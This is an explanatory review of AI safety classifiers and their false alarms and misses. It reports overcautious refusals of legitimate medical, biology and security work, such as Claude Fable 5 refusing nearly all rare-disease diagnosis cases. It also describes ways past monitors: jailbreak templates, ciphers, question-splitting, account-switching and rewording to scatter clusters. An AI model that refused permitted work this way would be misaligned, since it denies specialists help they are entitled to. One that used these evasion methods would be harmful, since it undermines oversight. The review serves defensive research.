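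Figures from different papers are hard to compare. GradSafe, which scores prompts using a model's gradients, flagged 5.9% of OR-Bench prompts in Alibaba's tests but only 0.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts in *HE-Guardrail* (2026). *HE-Guardrail* attributes its low rates for GradSafe and another detector to more permissive rules. Llama Guard flagged 2.2% of the same 1,000 prompts and stopped more attacks.

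### Differences between languages and subjects

Scorers make more mistakes in some languages than in others, but the published measures often combine false alarms with misses. In Alibaba's tests, WildGuard's average F1 on the main prompt datasets was 0.810, close to Qwen3Guard-Gen's 0.814. On a set covering 17 languages, WildGuard scored 0.726 and Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.865. F1 counts both kinds of error, so it isn't clear how many of WildGuard's additional errors on the multilingual set were harmless prompts flagged as harmful.

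The rate of false alarms also depends on the subject. Li and colleagues' embedding-based scorer had an AUROC of 0.960 for sexual content and 0.798 for illegal acts, a broad category that covers several kinds of crime. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of harmful prompts would mean flagging about 12% of harmless ones in the first category and 54% in the second. These figures are rough because the researchers took the labels from answers and applied them to the prompts.

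The largest measured differences by subject come from medicine. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on eight sets of questions. The model refused 17.4% of medical licensing questions in MedQA, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts in PubMedQA, and 99.4% of cases in RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses from a list of symptoms. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of each of these sets.

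Basic science made up 92.3% of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. On RareBench, the researchers reworded the prompt and tried the 1,115 refused cases again, and Fable 5 refused 90.7% of them a second time. The rate was 99.7% in a subset with many inherited metabolic disorders of childhood. It was 48.8% in another subset, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper gives these two rates as results for the original prompt, but its subset figures add up to the number of refusals in the second attempt.)

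A separate classifier probably caused many of these refusals. On specialist board questions, 87% of refusals contained no text, and the rest contained clinical reasoning that the system had blocked. Anthropic describes a biology and chemistry classifier for Fable 5, but says it targets dual-use content such as modifying viruses, which is very different from diagnosing a metabolic disorder. The cause remains uncertain because Okonkwo and colleagues could not see inside the system and asked each question only once.

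### Biologists and security staff

Wintermute and colleagues gave research tasks to 16 combinations of model and agent software. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published studies and wrote 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

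Most refusals came from the providers' filters, not the models. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model declined 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which the researchers attribute to the wording of the requests. Wintermute and colleagues describe the routine tasks as potentially dual-use, so refusing some of them may be defensible.

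*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controls the wording more tightly. It uses 47 sets of three protein-design prompts that share a task but differ in target. In one set, the targets are an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin that US authorities regulate. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95%.

A high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model recognises danger, so Weidener and colleagues also compute

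J = (share of dual-use prompts refused) − (share of benign prompts refused)

J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses 80% of dual-use prompts and 5% of benign ones has a J of 0.75, and one that refuses 95% of both has a J of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement on dual-use prompts. J treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable because those prompts also describe legitimate research.

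Both benchmarks come from companies that work in this field and may benefit from looser filters. Their examples still show why false alarms harm specialists more than other users. A scientist's AI agent may make dozens of requests to finish one job, and a single refusal can end the job. If each request has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm that ends the job, a 20-request job fails 88% of the time.

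Security staff also have harmless requests flagged. The systems that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged about 5% to 26% of harmless single-prompt security questions, such as requests to check code for vulnerabilities.

### Remedies and their costs

Training on hard negatives addresses the cause most directly, because it removes the link between a topic and the "harmful" label. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on expert-labelled security questions and on invented conversations that resemble a gradual attack but never become malicious. All the probes in their main comparison had this training, so the results don't show how much it helped. According to *BioTIER*, fine-tuning on FalseReject, a dataset covering 44 safety categories, can make chat models refuse fewer harmless prompts without making them less safe. This result concerns the models' own refusals, not the scores given by a separate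 scorer.

Good hard negatives require experts' time, and an attacker can imitate them, for example by presenting an attack as a code review. They also don't replace harmful examples. When Li and colleagues reduced the toxic share of their training data from 7.5% to 1%, the false positive rate at 90% detection rose from 10.8% to 21.0%.

The evidence for adding a second judge is clearer. In Alibaba's tests, PGuard flagged 0.215% of answers to Alpaca prompts. Adding a guard model that reasons before deciding reduced this to 0.056%, or 16 answers, so the second judge cleared about three-quarters of the flags. If it cleared the same share of the 500 false alarms in the opening example and none of the correct flags, 42% of the remaining flags would be right, up from 16%. As in other cascades, the second judge adds little computation. TrajGuard's judge made a similar difference.

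A judge can also make results worse in fields where it is weak. When Li and colleagues passed uncertain prompts to WildGuard, AUROC on XSTest rose from 0.62 to 0.94, but only because WildGuard judged 96% of the prompts. On HarmBench, where their own scorer was stronger, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.84. They recommend choosing the judge separately for each subject.

Separate thresholds for each field can reduce false flags on specialists' harmless text, but they also miss more harmful text. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for everyday text, 1 for harmless biology and 3.5 for harmful biology. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of everyday text and 9% of harmless biology, and misses 12% of harmful biology. Raising the threshold to 3.33 for biology reduces the share of harmless biology flagged to 1%, but increases the share of harmful biology missed to 43%.

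Verified access avoids some of this trade-off by using information that isn't in the text. If a virologist at a known laboratory and an anonymous user send the same request, the service can apply a higher threshold to the virologist. Wintermute and colleagues argue for different standards on open and access-controlled platforms but did not test this. Verification takes staff time and excludes students and independent researchers who can't prove their role. An attacker using a stolen account would also get the higher threshold.

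A service can also give a partial answer instead of refusing, so that a user whose harmless request is flagged still gets some help. Models already do this often. Weidener and colleagues classified 15.8% of all responses as partial, meaning they addressed the task but left out important parts. A partial answer is useful if it omits only the dangerous step, but the researchers' label doesn't show whether the omitted part was dangerous or was what the biologist needed. Attackers may also be able to combine several partial answers.

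Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 describes another milder response, in which the older Opus 4.8 answers any query that triggers the safeguards. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in their tests through Anthropic's API. All 1,945 refusals were labelled as coming from Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 gave the user no answer.

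## Why harm scores miss harmful text

Some harmful text scores no higher than harmless text, so no threshold separates the two. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows how this happens with disguised requests, though its experiment scores prompts rather than outputs.

### The same request in disguise

Doda's probes copy the design of SafeSwitch, which scores the hidden state at a prompt's last token and activates a separate refusal component if the score is high. Doda trained the probes only on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, then made 900 disguised prompts by putting harmful requests that were not in the training data into published jailbreak templates. The table shows percentages.

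| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Disguised requests caught | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

Lowering the threshold would catch more disguised requests, but the probes already flagged between a quarter and a third of XSTest prompts. The same probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, so unfamiliar data alone does not explain the misses. Doda did not report how many of the missed prompts led to harmful answers, so the miss rates don't show how much harmful output would have reached users.

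Each probe first compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers, which might discard the relevant information. Doda therefore trained wider probes that compress it to as many as 1,024 numbers. At the largest width, detection rose to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral (87.6%), and fell to 55.7% on OLMo3.

### What the probe's subspace leaves out

A probe that compresses a hidden state to 64 numbers can respond only to differences within a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Differences at right angles to that subspace leave the score unchanged. To measure how much of a direction d the probe can use, Doda computed

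E(d) = |Πd|² / |d|²

where Πd is the projection of d onto the probe's subspace.

Suppose hidden states have three numbers and the probe uses only the first. Harmless prompts average (0, 0, 0), plain harmful requests (3, 4, 0) and disguised ones (1, 0, 7). E, the share of the squared distance from the harmless average that comes from the first number, is 9/25 (36%) for plain requests and 1/50 (2%) for disguised ones. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe catches the plain requests and misses the disguised ones, although the disguised ones are further from the harmless average. The third number would easily separate disguised requests from harmless prompts, but it is zero for both classes in the training data, so training gives it no weight.

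In Doda's three models, E was 9.0 to 12.6% for the direction from harmless to plainly harmful training prompts, but only 2.4 to 3.5% for the direction from harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks. These models' hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so a random direction would average 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The probe therefore captures the difference between harmless prompts and missed jailbreaks only slightly better than a random difference.

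This is a weak explanation of the misses, because Doda selected the missed prompts by their low probe scores. Their average was therefore bound to be close to the harmless average along whatever features the probe uses. The direction also reflects the disguise, since jailbreak templates differ from ordinary prompts in length and style. Putting harmless requests in the same templates would help separate the effects of the disguise and the harmful request, but Doda did not report such a test.

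### Looking at earlier tokens

Doda also applied the probes to every token of the missed prompts. An automated search found the original request word for word in 35 to 55% of these prompts, depending on the model. In all of those, the score rose above the threshold within the request and fell below it by the last token. On Llama, the average score fell from 0.998 to 0.174.

A high token score inside a prompt is weak evidence of harm. The highest token score crossed the threshold in every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak, so taking the maximum flagged them all. The high scores inside jailbreaks therefore do not show that the probe detects the harm and then stops detecting it. The probes had learned only from last tokens, and the Gemini tests showed a similar problem when researchers trained a probe with one rule and scored with another.

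Doda got better results from a model of the whole token sequence:

1. Principal component analysis compresses each token's hidden state to 64 numbers, keeping the directions in which hidden states vary most.
2. A hidden Markov model learns what harmful prompts look like, and another learns what harmless ones look like. Each assumes that a prompt switches between two states, with its own typical hidden states in each and fixed probabilities of switching.
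3. For a new prompt of T tokens, the score is (log p_harmful − log p_harmless) / T, where each p is the probability of the sequence under one of the models.

This method caught 97 to 98% of the disguised prompts, including 652 of the 696 that the last-token probes had missed across the three models. It flagged 6 to 15% of XSTest. On every model it had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the last-token probes, so the gain does not come from a lower threshold.

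It is less clear that the method detects harm. The tests included no harmless requests in the same templates as the harmful ones, so the method might be reacting to long or unusual prompts. Within each test set, longer prompts scored at most moderately higher, but the large difference in length between the jailbreaks and the short XSTest questions could still have affected the results. Doda also did not test a version that ignores token order, which would show whether the sequence matters. The method has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it, and Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a defence.

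### Text unlike the training data

Even undisguised text can score low if nothing like it was in the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on prompts from 18 datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

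On some datasets, the probes missed far more attacks than the averages suggest. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. A probe on Qwen3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Doda's probes caught nearly all of HarmBench, so success on an unfamiliar dataset depends heavily on the training mix, the threshold and the choice of token. Moving the probe to the end of the chat template raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% in Fomin's tests.

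Rewording and typos can also lower scores, as in the Gemini tests and *Latent Undertow*.

Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its hidden state 89.1% of the time. Removing the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset lowered attack-detection accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

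Asking the model to classify the prompt, as David and Fomin did, helps more. On Llama, it raised the AUROC for HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91 when HarmBench was not in the training data. The average gain was much smaller, because the method helped most where the original probe was weakest.

### Combining scorers that miss different texts

Using several scorers can reduce misses if each fails on different texts. Fomin found that a probe and Llama Guard flagged very different percentages of prompts at similar false positive rates. The table gives these percentages.

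| Prompts | Llama Guard | Probe, tested on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9 | 59.5 |
| Instructions hidden in outside data | 27.4 | 53.1 |
| Harmless prompts | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Fomin did not test the two scorers together, but the table lets us calculate a range of results for a system that flags a prompt whenever either scorer does. It would catch between 59.5% and 88.4% of jailbreaks and flag between 3.7% and 6.7% of harmless prompts, depending on how much the scorers' flags overlap. Averaging the scores, as in Constitutional Classifiers++, is another way to use the differences between the scorers.

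### Context and computation that the scorer lacks

Some harmful texts do not contain enough information to reveal the harm. An answer in code words may look innocent to a scorer that cannot use the prompt, which is why Anthropic moved to scoring the whole exchange. But Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguised outputs can be understood without the prompt, so a scorer that misses those would gain more from better deciphering than from added context. A scorer limited to the exchange also lacks information about the user's other conversations and what the user plans to do with the answer.

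A scorer may also have too little computing power to recover the meaning. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit of this kind for prompt filters. It assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles cannot be solved faster than their designers intended. For any language model, there is then a somewhat slower one, and a way of writing prompts for it, with two properties:

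- The slower model responds to these prompts much as the original responds to openly harmful ones.
- No filter that runs much faster than the original model can reliably distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that every chatbot has this weakness. It also does not directly cover probes on the model's own hidden states, because the model has already done the heavy computation before the probe runs. A milder version of the problem does occur in practice. For example, TrajGuard's judge marked some requests written in cipher as safe.

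### Harm spread over several answers

An attacker can also ask several questions with harmless answers and combine what they learn. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, give a formal account of this. They measure how much a set of answers helps an attacker by

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question beforehand, and p₁ is the probability afterwards. If the attacker goes from 0.25 to 0.9, the leakage is 1.15, using natural logarithms. Going from 0.001 to 0.009 is a larger relative increase, but the leakage is only 0.02 because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

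Suppose a secret digit is the last digit of the sum of two random digits, and a model reveals each random digit in a separate answer. Either answer alone leaves every value of the secret equally likely, so its leakage is zero. Together, the answers raise the probability of the correct value from 0.1 to 1, a leakage of 2.3. Even a perfect scorer would give both answers zero if it judged each one separately.

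Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit on the total. If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, the expected leakage from k answers is at most

kε + D

where D measures how much the answers depend on one another, given what the attacker already believes. In the digit example, ε is zero and D accounts for all the leakage. When the answers are independent in this sense, D is zero, but the limit still grows with every answer.

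Guaranteeing a low total therefore makes a service less useful. One defence in the paper returns each answer with probability ε/L and otherwise returns nothing useful, where L is the most that any single answer could leak on average. If L is 1 and the developer wants a total of at most 1 over 100 independent answers, ε has to be 0.01. The service would then answer only 1% of questions on that subject, and its usefulness to honest users would fall in proportion. Glukhov and colleagues also prove more generally that any defence with such a guarantee restricts what honest users can learn if their questions are close to the forbidden ones.

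One study tested splitting up questions as an attack, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, with Llama Guard 3 screening both prompts and answers. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting up biology questions gave an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. It triggered the filter 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. The leakage advantage was statistically clear in three of four comparisons. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough stand-in for real misuse, which also requires practical skill.

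### Monitoring across accounts

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that scoring a user's conversations together works only if the provider can link them to one user, and a determined attacker can switch accounts. The paper suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make new accounts harder to get.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, link related activity without knowing who is behind it. They describe a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and split the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation later by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues' system tries to do this in real time:

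1. An ordinary monitor gives each request, with its conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system embeds the conversation and adds it to a cluster of similar ones from all accounts.
3. If the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model examines the most suspicious conversations together. It also does this when a single score is high but not high enough for refusal.

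For example, if five related conversations each score 0.4, none reaches a single-conversation threshold of 0.8, but their total of 2.0 exceeds a cluster threshold of 1.5.

The researchers tested the system on simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the system refused any part of it. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, while the ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. About 99% of requests had almost no added delay.

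This is a useful gain, but at that false positive rate the system would wrongly refuse 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic than in the simulation, and the system's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. Brown and colleagues say their monitor does not solve the problem.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Doda's and Fomin's results come from fixed test sets, which measure how many known texts a scorer misses. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If a scorer misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and services can ban them.

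Researchers have evaded activation-based scorers by optimising against them. More broadly, Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

A high detection rate on a known attack can therefore be misleading. The trade outlet CybersecAsia reports that after researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that the company says blocks the exploit in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks new attacks.

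Adaptive tests let testers study the defence and change their approach. Brown and colleagues gave six testers two months and full access to successive versions of their monitor, including its scores and clusters. The testers found that rewording could scatter related conversations across clusters and delay review. Old ambiguous examples also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the system to address both problems.

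Keeping records across accounts also helped the monitor in the exercise. Testers tended to reuse variations of the same jailbreak, so the monitor flagged their requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More activity within a single long conversation did not increase flagging after the first few thousand tokens.

Adaptive testers usually find some way through, so how much effort they need is a more informative measure than whether they succeed, as in Anthropic's bug bounty. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every leading model it tested, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. These figures cover each model's whole set of safeguards, so they do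 not show how much of the improvement came from harm scorers.

Researchers can also measure an attacker's effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

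AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who obtains a working jailbreak can reuse it until the developer blocks it, without repeating the effort of finding it.
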